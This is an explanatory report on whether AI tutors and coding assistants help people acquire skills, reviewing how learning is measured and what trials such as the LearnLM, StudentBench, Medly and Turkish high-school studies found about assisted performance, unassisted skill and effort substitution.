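# Do AI tutors and coding assistants lower the barrier to skill acquisition, and for whom?

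## What counts as learning a skill with AI, and how it is measured

Large language models are computer programs that write text, including code, in response to requests in ordinary language. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in late 2022, brought them to the general public, and students were among its early users. Developers have since set up some models as AI tutors, which teach mostly through hints, questions and feedback, whereas a general chatbot answers whatever the user asks. A coding assistant answers questions about code or writes pieces of it on request, and a coding agent plans, writes, runs and repairs code over many steps from a short instruction.

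AI tutors and coding assistants can help a person learn a skill, or they can do the work so that the person need not learn it. Economists, psychologists and education researchers have run trials to find out which happens, and to whom. One question is whether people who start with little skill end up with more than they would have had without the AI. Another is whether the gap between them and the most skilled people narrows. These questions are separate because everyone who starts with little skill can improve while the gap grows.

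### Three barriers

People learning a skill need someone to explain things and point out mistakes. A textbook can explain, but it can't correct a reader who keeps dividing where she should multiply. A private tutor can, and the American Institute for Boys and Men, a US research institute, estimates that human tutoring gives a struggling elementary-school pupil about four months of extra learning on average. Few families can pay for a private tutor. AI tutors most obviously lower this barrier of price, because a language model can explain the same step repeatedly, at any hour, for almost no money.

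Learners have to do many exercises of a suitable kind and difficulty themselves to acquire a skill, because explanation alone is not enough. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points to the "doer effect", the recurring finding that active practice predicts learning better than reading or watching does. Part of the reason may be what psychologists call desirable difficulties. Recalling an answer or finding one's own mistake makes practice slower and more annoying, but often makes the learning last longer. Software can lower the barrier to practice by choosing the next problem well and marking the answer immediately. It can also raise the barrier through effort substitution, in which learners let the AI do the thinking the exercise was meant to prompt.

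Another barrier is the time it takes a beginner to make anything people would want. A novice programmer may study for months before writing a useful program, and some give up first. Coding agents have greatly lowered this barrier, because the beginner describes the program and the agent writes it. A working program may give her a reason to find out how it works, but she may also learn nothing because she no longer needs to know.

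### Assisted performance and unassisted skill

Assisted performance is what a person produces while the AI is available. Unassisted skill is what they can do later without it, and learning means a gain in unassisted skill. Assisted performance is the right measure of whether beginners can produce something useful, but it can't be used to judge whether they have learned.

Suppose a school gives half its pupils a chatbot to use while everyone works through fifty algebra problems. The pupils with the chatbot get 45 right and the others get 30. These scores don't show whether the chatbot helped anyone learn algebra, because pupils who copied its answers without reading them could have scored just as well. A bigger trial would have the same problem. To measure what the pupils learned, the school has to test both groups again without the chatbot.

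*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments in which practice scores were a misleading guide to learning. In one, people learned to calculate the volumes of four kinds of solid. Those who practiced one kind at a time solved more problems during practice than those who practiced the kinds in mixed order, but fewer a week later. In another, British postal workers who practiced typing for many hours a day mastered a new keyboard code in fewer days than colleagues who spread the practice out, but retained it less well. Soderstrom and Bjork also found that learners tend to take smooth performance as a sign that they are learning, so asking students whether an AI taught them anything is a poor substitute for testing them.

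The timing of a test also matters. Researchers who study physical skills, as in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles*, distinguish a test straight after practice from a retention test hours or days later, and use a transfer test to check whether the learner can handle a changed version of the task. An immediate test may detect gains that soon fade, or miss differences that appear only later. In *Far transfer of retrieval-practice benefits*, students who quizzed themselves and students who reread the material did about equally well at first, but after a week the self-quizzers were ahead, largely because the rereaders' scores had fallen. An unassisted test on the day of the lesson is therefore some evidence of learning, but one given a week or a term later is better evidence.

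For many jobs, performance with AI is what matters, because workers will still have the AI. An employer pays for what an accountant does with a spreadsheet and does not care how she would manage on paper. Performance without AI matters more for a pupil facing an exam without a chatbot, or for a worker who must notice when the AI's answer is wrong. In either case, researchers should not report one as the other.

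### How large an effect is

Trials use different tests, so researchers convert their results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. An effect of 0.25 SD means that the AI group's average score is a quarter of a standard deviation above the comparison group's. *Reporting*, a training module from the What Works Clearinghouse, the US government's service for rating education research, shows how to convert effects into percentiles: an effect of 0.4 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 66th. By the same conversion, 0.25 SD would move the student to about the 60th percentile and 0.10 SD to about the 54th.

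The labels many researchers learned, 0.2 SD as small and 0.8 SD as large, come from the psychologist Jacob Cohen. He based them on laboratory experiments, mostly with American undergraduates, and effects in real schools are almost never as large as 0.8 SD. *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (Kraft, 2020) argues that effects Cohen would call small are large for a programme in the field. Kraft's cut-offs, as the Center for Global Development summarises them, put "small" below 0.05 SD and "large" above 0.20. The median effect among his studies, all from rich countries, was 0.10 SD. *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?* (Evans and Yuan, 2022) found the same median among randomized trials in poorer countries, with a tenth of the effects above 0.45 SD. Human tutoring, at about 0.29 SD, counts as large on Kraft's scale.

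Effect sizes also vary with study size. Evans and Yuan found a median effect of 0.23 SD in trials with at most 732 students and 0.06 SD in trials with more than 4,974. Journals may be more likely to publish a small study when its result is striking, or small pilots may be easier to run well. Evans and Yuan also warn that a standard deviation may not represent the same amount of learning across different tests and populations.

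A meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of 69 studies of ChatGPT and similar tools reported an average effect of 0.7 SD on students' academic performance, a figure that advocates of AI in schools can easily misread. That effect would be larger than those of at least nine in ten of the programmes collected by Kraft and by Evans and Yuan. The likely reason it is so large, according to Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, is that it mostly reflects success on the task at hand, although the meta-analysis's title refers to learning. They call for retention and transfer tests instead.

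Trials can report the effect of being offered an AI tool or the effect of using it, and the two are easily confused. In a randomized trial, chance decides who is offered the tool, so the groups are alike on average at the start and researchers can attribute later differences to the AI. If 40 of every 100 pupils offered a tutor use it and gain 0.25 SD each, while the other 60 ignore it and gain nothing, the average gain is 0.10 SD. This average is the effect of the offer, known as the "intention to treat" effect. J-PAL's *Threats and Analysis*, a teaching guide from a research network that runs trials of social programmes, explains how non-users dilute it. Researchers accept the dilution because the 40 users chose to use the tutor, and keen pupils might have done better anyway. Dividing 0.10 by 0.4, the share who used the tutor, gives the 0.25 SD effect on users, provided the offer had no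 effect on pupils who ignored it. A school deciding whether to buy licences will usually need the effect of the offer.

### Who gains, and what happens to the gap

An average effect can hide a large gain for some learners and a loss for others. To see who gains, researchers fit an equation of this form to the scores:

score = a + b(AI) + c(starting level) + d(AI × starting level)

Here AI is 1 for a learner who got the tool and 0 for one who did not. Starting level is the learner's skill before the trial, in SD above or below the average, so an average student has a starting level of 0. Then a is the average student's score without AI, and b is what the AI adds to it. Without AI, a student's score rises by c for each SD of starting level, and d is the extra effect of the AI for each SD. If d is positive, the AI helps stronger students more and the gap widens. If d is negative, it helps weaker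 students more and the gap narrows. If d is zero, the AI changes everyone's score by the same amount.

For a learner with starting level s, the whole effect of the AI is b + d × s. Take invented values of b = 0.20 and d = 0.10. A student 1 SD below average gains 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 SD. A student 1 SD above gains 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 SD. Both have learned more than they would have without the AI, and the distance between them has grown by 0.20 SD. Other invented values give quite different stories:

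| b | d | Student 1 SD below average | Student 1 SD above average | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | gains 0.10 | gains 0.30 | grows by 0.20 |
| 0.20 | −0.10 | gains 0.30 | gains 0.10 | shrinks by 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | loses 0.05 | gains 0.15 | grows by 0.20 |
| −0.10 | −0.10 | no change | loses 0.20 | shrinks by 0.20 |

In the last row, the gap closes even though nobody has learned anything extra, so a headline about AI "closing the gap" could describe either that row or the second.

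Research on programmes for children gives reason to expect a positive d. Ceci and Papierno (2005), in *The rhetoric and reality of gap closing*, argued that many programmes widen the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged children when schools offer them to everyone. *Mind the Gap*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review article on their work, gives the example of the television programme *Sesame Street*. Children from better-off homes watched it more often, and their parents had more toys and books to follow up the lessons. However, a patient AI tutor might help pupils who never had a tutor the most, which would make d negative.

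Starting level has to be measured before the trial. EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments, advises in *10 Things to Know About Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* against sorting people by anything the treatment could have changed. An easy test on which strong students already score full marks will make d look negative whatever they learned. The value of d for assisted performance also doesn't carry over to unassisted skill. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, fitted the same equation to a business writing task, with two education groups in place of starting level. The gap between the groups was 0.548 SD without AI and 0.139 SD with it, so d was about −0.41. On questions immediately afterwards, with the AI off, the less educated people in the AI group trailed by 0.200 SD.

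### How much sound evidence exists

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, November 2026) gives the fullest count of studies that can support claims about the effects of AI in schooling from kindergarten to the end of high school. It draws on the initiative's repository of research on AI in education, which grew by 868 papers in the nine months to the end of June 2026. Of these, 201 described randomized trials or quasi-experiments, which compare carefully matched groups without random assignment. After a language model did the first screening, researchers read 97 papers closely and found 32 that could support a claim about cause and effect. An earlier review in March had found 20, bringing the total to 52, of which 42 were on tools for students.

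Walker and colleagues acknowledge that the screening could have missed good work, and most of the papers in the repository are preprints. The larger problem is that the 52 cover a narrow range of settings and durations. Most of the new student studies took place in universities, and only five in American schools. Most were short. Some found that gains were still present three days to a week later, but Walker and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet show whether AI can produce long-term learning gains.

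Fan sorts the evidence differently, by how reliably a study can identify the effect of how people use AI. In the strongest studies, of which Fan counts only three, researchers randomly assign the form of help, for example full answers for one group and hints for another. In the next grade, researchers randomly assign access to AI and then observe how people use it. These trials give a sound estimate of the effect of access, but they can't establish why people who asked for explanations learned more than people who asked for solutions, because better students may be more likely to ask for explanations. The weakest grade consists of usage records, such as the millions of conversations that the AI company Anthropic has classified, which almost never include a test of what the user can do alone.

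Fan calls the resulting blind spot the "stock–formation gap". Usage records cover enormous numbers of people, many of them using skills they already have, while the formation of new skill is measured only in much smaller trials. In Anthropic's data, occupations that require a bachelor's degree or more had an average AI exposure of 12 to 13 percent, against less than 1 percent for those that require little preparation. Fan concludes that AI reliably raises assisted performance, that its effects on unassisted skill range from clearly negative to clearly positive, and that nobody can yet make a claim about whole populations in either direction. These conclusions call for some caution because Fan gathered studies by following citations rather than by systematic search, and one of the three top-grade experiments only partly measured unassisted learning. Fan also puts the largest trials at about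 a thousand people, but the Stanford list includes a randomized trial with nearly 7,000 pupils and another with 28,833 students.

Walker and colleagues found little new evidence on inequality and could not tell whether AI narrows or widens educational gaps. Part of the difficulty is sample size. When a trial is split into a weaker and a stronger half, the difference between the two halves' effects has twice the margin of error of the overall effect, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many people. Ten of the 28 student studies that Walker and colleagues added in November had fewer than a hundred participants.

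## How AI tutors teach: explanations, hints and the choice of problems

Long before language models existed, researchers built "intelligent tutoring systems" that estimated what a pupil knew, gave hints and instant feedback, and chose a suitable next exercise. Some of these systems taught about as well as human tutors, according to reviews cited in *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani et al., 2026). Their weakness, according to the American education news outlet The Hechinger Report, was that many students did not want to use them. Language models improve on this software at some steps of a lesson but hardly at all at others.

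### One exchange, step by step

A pupil asked to multiply out 3(x + 2) might answer 3x + 2, multiplying the x by 3 but not the 2. Older software can use only the kinds of answer its developers planned for, usually a number or a choice from a list. On Eedi, a maths platform that hundreds of British secondary schools use, she picks one of four options, so the software records her answer but not how she reached it. A language model can also read written working, an unfinished program or a typed remark that the 2 "stays as it is". Medly, an AI tutor for the GCSE exams that English pupils take at about 16, marks extended written answers against the exam boards' criteria.

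However, pupils with a chatbot can easily skip attempting a problem themselves. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pupil in a Python course in Taipei who had to write a program that recognises odd numbers. The pupil asked the tutor how to solve it, then for a hint, then for the answer. The tutor kept asking what the pupil had tried, because the researchers had instructed it to withhold answers until pupils showed real effort. A chatbot without such instructions simply gives the answer. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues, pupils who had AI help without safeguards did better in practice but worse afterwards, when they worked without it.

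Next the tutor has to work out what went wrong. Eedi's question writers have linked every wrong option to a named misconception, so the software can respond to 3x + 2 with a hint about multiplying everything in the bracket. This works well, but only for errors the writers foresaw. A language model can try to diagnose any error, but it may be wrong. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a test of LearnLM, a Google model for teaching. The test avoided that risk because Eedi's existing software identified the misconception and gave it to the model along with the question.

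In StudentBench, by contrast, AI tutors inferred each student's weak points from a 27-question test. The tutors also wrote their own practice problems and answer keys, and students could dispute a marked answer. Students who worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini disputed about 11 percent of the maths problems they answered, the highest rate in the study. Some of those students were surely mistaken, but a beginner may well believe a wrong answer key.

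The tutor then gives a hint or an explanation. Older software shows the same text to everyone who chose 3x + 2, and a pupil who doesn't understand it can do little except reread it. A language model can rephrase the explanation, work through an example with a number in place of x, or ask the pupil what the bracket means and respond to her answer. Google and Eedi instructed LearnLM to teach by asking such questions, and 17 experienced teachers checked all 3,617 messages it drafted before pupils saw them. The teachers sent 74.4 percent unchanged and found five factual errors.

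Teachers changed the pace of the conversation in 44 percent of their edits. LearnLM kept asking pupils to explain answers they had already got right, and one teacher said some pupils "just got frustrated". About a fifth of the edits changed the tone. For example, teachers liked to greet pupils they had helped before, which LearnLM could not do because its instructions contained nothing about earlier sessions.

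Finally, the pupil needs another problem that is neither too easy nor too hard. Much of the design of the older systems goes into choosing it, whereas most chatbots don't choose one and only respond to what the user asks. Chung told The Hechinger Report that students "usually don't know what they don't know", which makes them poor judges of what to practise.

### Trials of explanation and dialogue

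The LearnLM trial compared dialogue directly with the stored hints of older software. It ran in five British secondary schools in May and June 2025, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. Chance assigned 91 of them to pre-written hints and 74 to live tutoring by chat. For each tutoring session, chance also decided whether a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM, which Google had built on its Gemini 2.0 Flash model, drafted them for a human tutor to check. Pupils got help after answering a question wrongly, and then tried again:

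| Share of correct answers after an error | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, checked by a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one later question on the same topic, counting the second attempt | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The large differences in the top row are weak evidence of learning, because the pupils had just discussed that question. The next unit tests unassisted skill better, because pupils met a new topic and had to answer before getting any help. In that unit, human tutors' lead over stored hints shrank from about 26 percentage points to 4.5. LearnLM with a supervising tutor was 5.5 points ahead of human tutors alone, with a plausible range from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. The LearnLM team estimated a 93.6 percent probability that the supervised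 LearnLM was really better.

Google, which made the model, and Eedi, which owns the platform, ran the trial together. A teacher could veto any message the AI wrote, so the result doesn't apply to a pupil alone with a chatbot. Because the same pupils had both kinds of session, the trial also could not measure the cumulative effect of months of AI tutoring. Some tutors said they had picked up new ways of questioning from LearnLM. If they used these in their own sessions, the trial would have underestimated the difference between the two kinds of session.

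Eedi's *Launched* describes a larger second trial with Google DeepMind. It has 1,525 pupils in ten schools, lasts 12 weeks and ends with STAR Maths, a standardized test that neither company wrote. Each pupil gets static practice material, a human tutor, an AI tutor with teaching instructions, or the same AI tutor with added information about the pupil. Teachers still check every AI message. The Learning Engineering Virtual Institute funds Eedi's grant for the trial, and Eedi planned to publish results in summer 2026.

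StudentBench tested AI tutors working without supervision. Northcutt and colleagues recruited 2,383 adults, most of them aged 18 to 24, through the careers platform Handshake, whose AI division ran and funded the study. Each participant took a 27-question test in maths or verbal reasoning, in the style of the GRE, an American graduate school admissions exam. They reviewed their mistakes for about five minutes. Random assignment determined whether they spent the next hour chatting in writing with one of 13 AI tutors, on a video call with an expert human tutor, or, in the control group, watching videos unrelated to the GRE. Everyone then took a second test without help, with new questions of matching difficulty. The AI tutors ran on models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot, and all had the same short instructions.

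The control group improved by 7.8 percentage points, presumably from having taken one test and reviewed it. Students with a human tutor improved by 14.9 points, and students with an AI tutor by 12.1 to 16.0 points, depending on the model. Compared with the control group, AI tutoring added 6.15 points, or between one and two more correct answers out of 27. Without a control group, the effect of the AI would have looked more than twice as large. Starting scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so the gain was roughly 0.3 SD, close to the usual estimate for human tutoring in schools. In maths, the gain was clear for students in the lower half of starting scores and uncertain for the top quarter, who had less room to improve.

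Northcutt and colleagues also conclude that AI and human tutors taught equally well. They counted the two as equivalent if the plausible range for the difference lay wholly within 4.09 points either way, or 0.25 SD of the students' gains, because a small study can miss a real difference. Human tutors were ahead by 0.58 points, with a range from 2.18 points ahead to 1.03 points behind, which met this test. The maths results alone also met it, but the verbal reasoning results, where human tutors were ahead by 2.19 points, did not.

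The comparison includes only 140 sessions with nine human tutors in each subject, so much depends on how good those tutors were. When the researchers accounted for students sharing a tutor but not for starting scores or test version, neither subject's result passed the statistical test. *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026), an article in the British education magazine Tes, reports that another study found human teachers more effective than AI tutors and one AI tool poor at giving feedback.

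The choice of model seems to have mattered little. A panel of 51 expert tutors compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems and tended to prefer those from Anthropic's models, but Northcutt and colleagues could not detect any difference in how much students learned within an hour from the 12 models used in both subjects. With about 160 sessions per model, they could have detected only fairly large differences.

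Practice was more closely related to learning. In maths, every ten additional problems a student solved correctly were associated with a gain of about 5.6 points, after adjusting for starting score. Students also wrote more messages to tutors that replied quickly. These correlations were not significant in verbal reasoning, and keener students may both solve more problems and learn more. No group spent the hour on practice problems without a tutor, so the study's 6-point gain combines the effects of dialogue and exercises. Given the doer effect, the exercises may account for a good part of it.

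The AI tutors were far cheaper than the human ones. Gemma 4 31B, a small open model from Google, cost about 7 cents in computing per session, while the market rate for a human tutor is $75 an hour. Gemma was one of six models that individually passed the equivalence test, but the researchers ran twelve such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, which makes it more likely that a model passed by chance. Even if Gemma teaches somewhat worse than a person, it almost removes price as a barrier. Northcutt and colleagues tested students only immediately after the session, so they don't know whether the gains would last a month.

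For many students, the alternative to an AI tutor is a class rather than a private tutor. Kestin, Miller and colleagues compared an AI tutor with in-class active learning in a randomized trial in a Harvard physics course (*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, 2025). In active learning, students work on problems and discuss them instead of listening to a lecture. The tutor's designers had written detailed course content into its instructions, a feature that *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) singles out. Students learned more with the tutor, in less time, and reported higher engagement and motivation, according to the summary in *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*. Active learning usually beats lectures, so this was a demanding comparison. But Li, Bray and colleagues cite the trial among studies that lasted hours or weeks rather than a full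 term (*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, 2026), and Harvard students are better prepared than most learners.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports on Medly's trials of its AI tutor in English schools, with separate trials in biology, chemistry and physics. Pupils aged about 13 to 15 revised a topic they had already covered in class, for about 30 minutes a week over four weeks. They were randomly assigned to revise with Medly or with any other resources they liked. Pupils with Medly scored 13.95 marks out of 35 on the final test and the others 11.39, an effect of 0.33 SD with a plausible range from 0.18 to 0.48. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) lists an effect of 0.26 SD on an unassisted test for an eight-week trial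 of Google's Gemini in Sierra Leone.

The Medly estimate is less secure than its range suggests. Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 285 did not take the last one, and more dropped out of the control group (33.2 percent) than the Medly group (27.7 percent). If the pupils who dropped out would have scored differently from those who stayed, the estimate is off. An AI marked the tests, and the marks were checked by class teachers, who could have known which pupils had used Medly. The researchers received a classroom survey from only six of the 39 teacher trials, so they have little evidence on how seriously the control pupils revised. Medly paid for the evaluation, which the research organisation WhatWorked Education carried out. Harrison and colleagues call the result preliminary.

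### How an algorithm picks the next problem

Chung and colleagues tested the choice of problems separately from the quality of the conversation. They started from Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method that Corbett and Anderson published in the 1990s and that remains popular in adaptive software. It tracks the probability P that a pupil has mastered a skill and revises it after every answer. After a wrong answer, the new value is

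P × s / (P × s + (1 − P) × (1 − g))

Here s is the chance that a pupil who has mastered the skill slips up, and g is the chance that a pupil who has not mastered it guesses correctly. The software then allows for what the pupil may have learned from the problem by moving P a fraction t of the way towards 1. With invented values of P = 0.40, s = 0.10, g = 0.20 and t = 0.10, a wrong answer lowers P to about 0.08, and the allowance for learning raises it to 0.17. After four wrong answers in a row, P is about 0.11, and further wrong answers barely change it.

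This method works poorly for programming, because code rarely runs the first time. It treats a missing colon and a complete misunderstanding of loops as equally wrong, so its estimate of a competent beginner's skill might never rise.

Chung and colleagues therefore describe each pupil by three numbers: her performance at the start of a module, the highest level she could reach by solving all its problems, and the speed at which she learns. The algorithm can't observe these numbers, so it gives each possible combination a probability. It bases the initial probabilities on a survey and, where available, the pupil's work in earlier modules. After each problem, a language model uses her code and her conversation with the chatbot to estimate how many serious attempts she made and whether she was trying to understand or just trying to get the answer. Adding a missing check to a program counts as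 a serious attempt, but tidying its spacing doesn't. The algorithm then raises the probability of the combinations that fit this behaviour and lowers the probability of the others.

To choose the next problem, the algorithm simulates many possible sequences of problems at four levels of difficulty. It predicts how much the pupil would have mastered by the end of each sequence and gives her the first problem of the best one. Once she has solved it, the algorithm updates the probabilities and simulates again. For example, a pupil might be about equally likely to be a fast learner who started low or a slow learner already near her limit. If she solves a medium problem in one serious attempt, she is more likely to be the fast learner, and the algorithm will probably choose a harder problem next. If she needs six attempts, it is more likely to keep her at the same level.

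The researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania and National Taiwan University, tested their algorithm in a five-month Python course in 2025. Their partners were Taipei's city government, the American Innovation Center and the American Institute in Taiwan. All pupils had the same lessons, the same chatbot and the same bank of problems, which language models had written and teaching assistants had checked. The researchers randomly assigned pupils to get problems either in a fixed order from easy to hard or in an order the algorithm chose. The course ended with an in-person written exam, taken without digital devices and marked by external graders.

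Pupils with the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher than the other group. Both groups had the AI tutor, so the trial shows the effect of the order but can't show whether the tutor itself helped. Chung and colleagues analysed 770 of the 1,047 participants, excluding those who dropped out, those whom staff flagged for cheating, and some others. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups. Their paper equates the gain with six to nine months of schooling, but Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". On Kraft's scale for school programmes, 0.15 SD is a medium effect, which is respectable for a change that required no extra teaching.

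Pupils who called themselves beginners in Python gained 0.215 SD, whereas those with experience gained only 0.008 SD. Chung and colleagues attribute this to course designers usually setting a fixed order of problems to suit the average pupil. Beginners then reach the hard problems whether or not they are ready, while experienced pupils can cope with almost any order. In a pilot study that assigned problem difficulty at random, harder problems helped students who already knew some Python but not beginners. This fits the explanation, but the pilot had only 28 students. Experienced pupils may also have gained little because they had less left to learn for an introductory exam.

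The adaptive order may have worked largely by getting pupils to practise for longer. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but according to The Hechinger Report, pupils practised for about an hour per module with the adaptive order and half an hour or less with the fixed one. In a statistical analysis of how problem order affected exam scores, extra time and extra attempts accounted for almost the whole gain. The study did not randomly assign practice time, so the analysis can't prove that extra practice caused the gain, and another half-hour of problems in the fixed order might have helped as much. Still, the pupils chose to spend the extra time, and keeping students working was the hardest problem for older tutoring systems. These pupils had volunteered for a course that could strengthen their college applications, and many had highly educated parents, so less motivated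 pupils might not respond in the same way.

### Tools that teachers build

Companies or researchers design most AI tutors, and teachers have to fit their lessons around them. Li and colleagues instead let university instructors design the tools. Their trial ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026 and covered 7,200 students in 55 classes at 19 universities, in subjects such as statistics, data analysis and forecasting. Every instructor proposed an AI tool for their course. The researchers grouped similar classes and randomly assigned instructors to introduce their tools immediately or a term later.

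The instructors produced 33 kinds of tool, and most classes used a mixture. Common ones were homework coaches that ask questions without giving the answer, generators of practice exams, and guides to the course material. In eight classes students interacted with simulated people, such as a sceptical investor or a factory owner with a business problem to solve.

Because whole classes got the tools, Li and colleagues had to allow for differences between courses. They compared each class's scores with those from earlier years of the same course under the same instructor, then compared the changes in classes with and without the tools. If scores rose by 4 points in classes with a new tool and by 1 point in those still waiting for one, the estimated effect would be 3 points. For exam results, they used only proctored, in-person exams that ruled out help from AI. The tools raised scores by 0.32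 SD in the analysis of individual students and by 0.26 SD in the analysis of class averages. Both estimates are imprecise, with ranges of 0.06 to 0.59 and 0.02 to 0.51, so the true effect could be quite small.

Engagement and student satisfaction did not change detectably. The engagement data were mostly attendance, homework completion and activity on the course website. Students could have worked harder with an AI coach at home without it appearing in these records, so the result doesn't conflict with the extra practice time in Taipei.

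Li and colleagues can't tell which of the 33 kinds of tool helped, or separate the effect of the AI from that of instructors rethinking their courses. Instructors in both groups got technical support and planned a tool, but only those with immediate access had to put their plans into practice that term. Several tools also drilled students on problems much like those in the exam, and one student valued questions "close to the ones I could expect". Higher scores may therefore partly reflect better exam preparation rather than a broader command of the subject.

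Li and colleagues dropped ten class-terms (one term of one class) because the exams did not reliably exclude AI. The rule is sensible, but they had not registered it in advance, which adds some uncertainty. Many of the participating instructors also co-wrote the paper. Northwestern University and the University of Michigan paid for the research, and a Google team helped build the platform on which instructors could set up their tools.

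Li and colleagues attribute the gains to instructors' control over the tools, and contrast their result with trials in which students did worse with AI that researchers or administrators had chosen. In one such case, an AI assistant reduced college students' engagement and hurt their grades (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). But Li and colleagues' trial can't show that instructor-built tools work better, because it gave no class a centrally designed tutor. Pupils also gained from Medly and from the Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone, both of which companies designed.

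## When the AI does the learner's work

A pupil solving 2x + 7 = 19 for homework must remember to subtract the 7 first, work out x, and check that x = 6 fits. If she halves the 2x and the 19 but forgets to halve the 7, her answer won't fit and she has to find the mistake. Her teacher doesn't need the value of x and set the exercise so that she would practice recalling the method and finding her mistakes.

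A pupil with a chatbot open can paste in an equation, copy out the answer and hand in perfect homework without practising how to solve it. This is effort substitution, and pupils can do it without meaning to, because general chatbots offer solutions unasked. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) classified the replies that students got from an assistant with no teaching instructions. More than 95 percent of the replies explained or solved the problem, and hints were rare.

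She may not notice what she has lost, because each step of a finished solution looks obvious as she reads it. Soderstrom and Bjork found that people tend to mistake that ease for learning. Her marks have also gone up. The first sign of a problem comes in an exam, perhaps weeks later, when she has little reason to connect it with the chatbot.

### The Turkish trial

The best-known test of effort substitution took place in high-school maths classes in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils, covering about 15 percent of the maths curriculum. In a 90-minute session, pupils practised problems and then took a closed-book exam on the same topic. One group practised without AI. A second used GPT Base, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT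 Tutor, the same model instructed to give teacher-designed hints and withhold the answer.

| Compared with pupils who had no AI | Practice problems, with the AI | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more solved | 17% lower score |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more solved | no detectable difference |

The GPT Tutor group solved more than twice as many practice problems as the pupils without AI but did about as well in the exam. Hints seem to have prevented the harm, but the exam detected no extra learning.

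The 17 percent is a share of the comparison group's average score, which makes the harm sound larger than it does in standard deviations (SD), the usual scale. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, by Contractor and Reyes, reports that the two AI groups differed by 0.18 SD on the exam, which is still close to Kraft's cut-off for a large effect.

Alp Sungu, one of Bastani's co-authors, told the education magazine Tech & Learning that students "potentially use it as an answer machine". The researchers made this easy by loading the practice problems into the chatbot beforehand, so pupils did not have to type them in. The pupils who had done worse did not think they had learned less. But the trial had only short sessions, so it can't show what happens when pupils use chatbots of their own choosing for months.

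### Homework in ordinary schools

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 (ages of about 12 to 18) in a county in central China for up to 30 months. Nobody gave these pupils an AI, but in a June 2025 survey about 80 percent said they had started using one, and when. The researchers compared the change in scores among pupils who started in a given month with the change over the same period among pupils who never started. This comparison gives the effect of AI only if the two groups' scores would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they had up to the starting month.

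Over about six months, the AI users' homework scores rose by 18 percent and their time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 percent. Losses took longer to appear in the entrance exams for high school and college, which cover several years of material. Pupils who had used AI for two years or more scored 24 percent lower in the high school exam and 18 percent lower in the college exam. Monthly exam scores fell by about 5 percent among pupils who reported using AI for an hour a week or less, and by 30 percent among those who reported five hours or more.

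Strömberg and colleagues could not see what pupils typed, so they looked for signs of copying in the homework platform's timestamps. Pupils without AI almost never finished an assignment in under 50 minutes, but 81 percent of those who had used AI for more than five months did. Their homework scores were about what a chatbot would get on similar problems, but their exam scores were very low. AI users who took 50 to 65 minutes did as well in exams as non-users who took equally long. These AI users had not been unusually good pupils beforehand.

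The size of the loss is uncertain. A fall of 20 percent equals 1.4 SD of pupils' average scores, but this figure is large partly because averaging over seven to nine subjects makes pupils look more alike, which shrinks the standard deviation. In maths alone the loss was 0.84 SD, still nearly three times what human tutoring usually adds. Yet pupils saved only 2.2 to 2.8 hours of homework a week, or 5 to 6 percent of all study time. Strömberg and colleagues reply that doing exercises is an unusually productive way to study, and that pupils who outsource their weekend homework probably outsource other work too and then get less out of lessons.

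Another explanation is that some pupils lost interest in school and turned to chatbots at the same time. But only five non-users in the sample had a comparable collapse over six months, and such collapses were just as rare in 2022 and 2023, when few pupils used AI. The starting dates are a harder problem, because pupils reported them from memory, though they were asked to check when they had registered. The estimated loss was about 25 percent for pupils who said they had started in October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of them probably got the date wrong or were thinking of an older homework app. The direction of the effect is more credible than its estimated size.

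The loss was largest among pupils who had started out strongest, at 24 percent for the top third compared with 16 percent for the bottom third. The gap between them narrowed only because the strongest pupils lost more.

Teachers could not easily see this. A pupil's average across all subjects almost never falls by 20 percent, but a maths teacher sees only maths, and scores in a single subject fall that far in about 4 percent of cases anyway. Teachers also could no longer rely on homework to spot the problem, because among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with the best homework had the worst exam results. Pupils themselves may have had a "deceptive sense of fluency", according to *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth*, a newspaper report on the research (Zhang, 2026).

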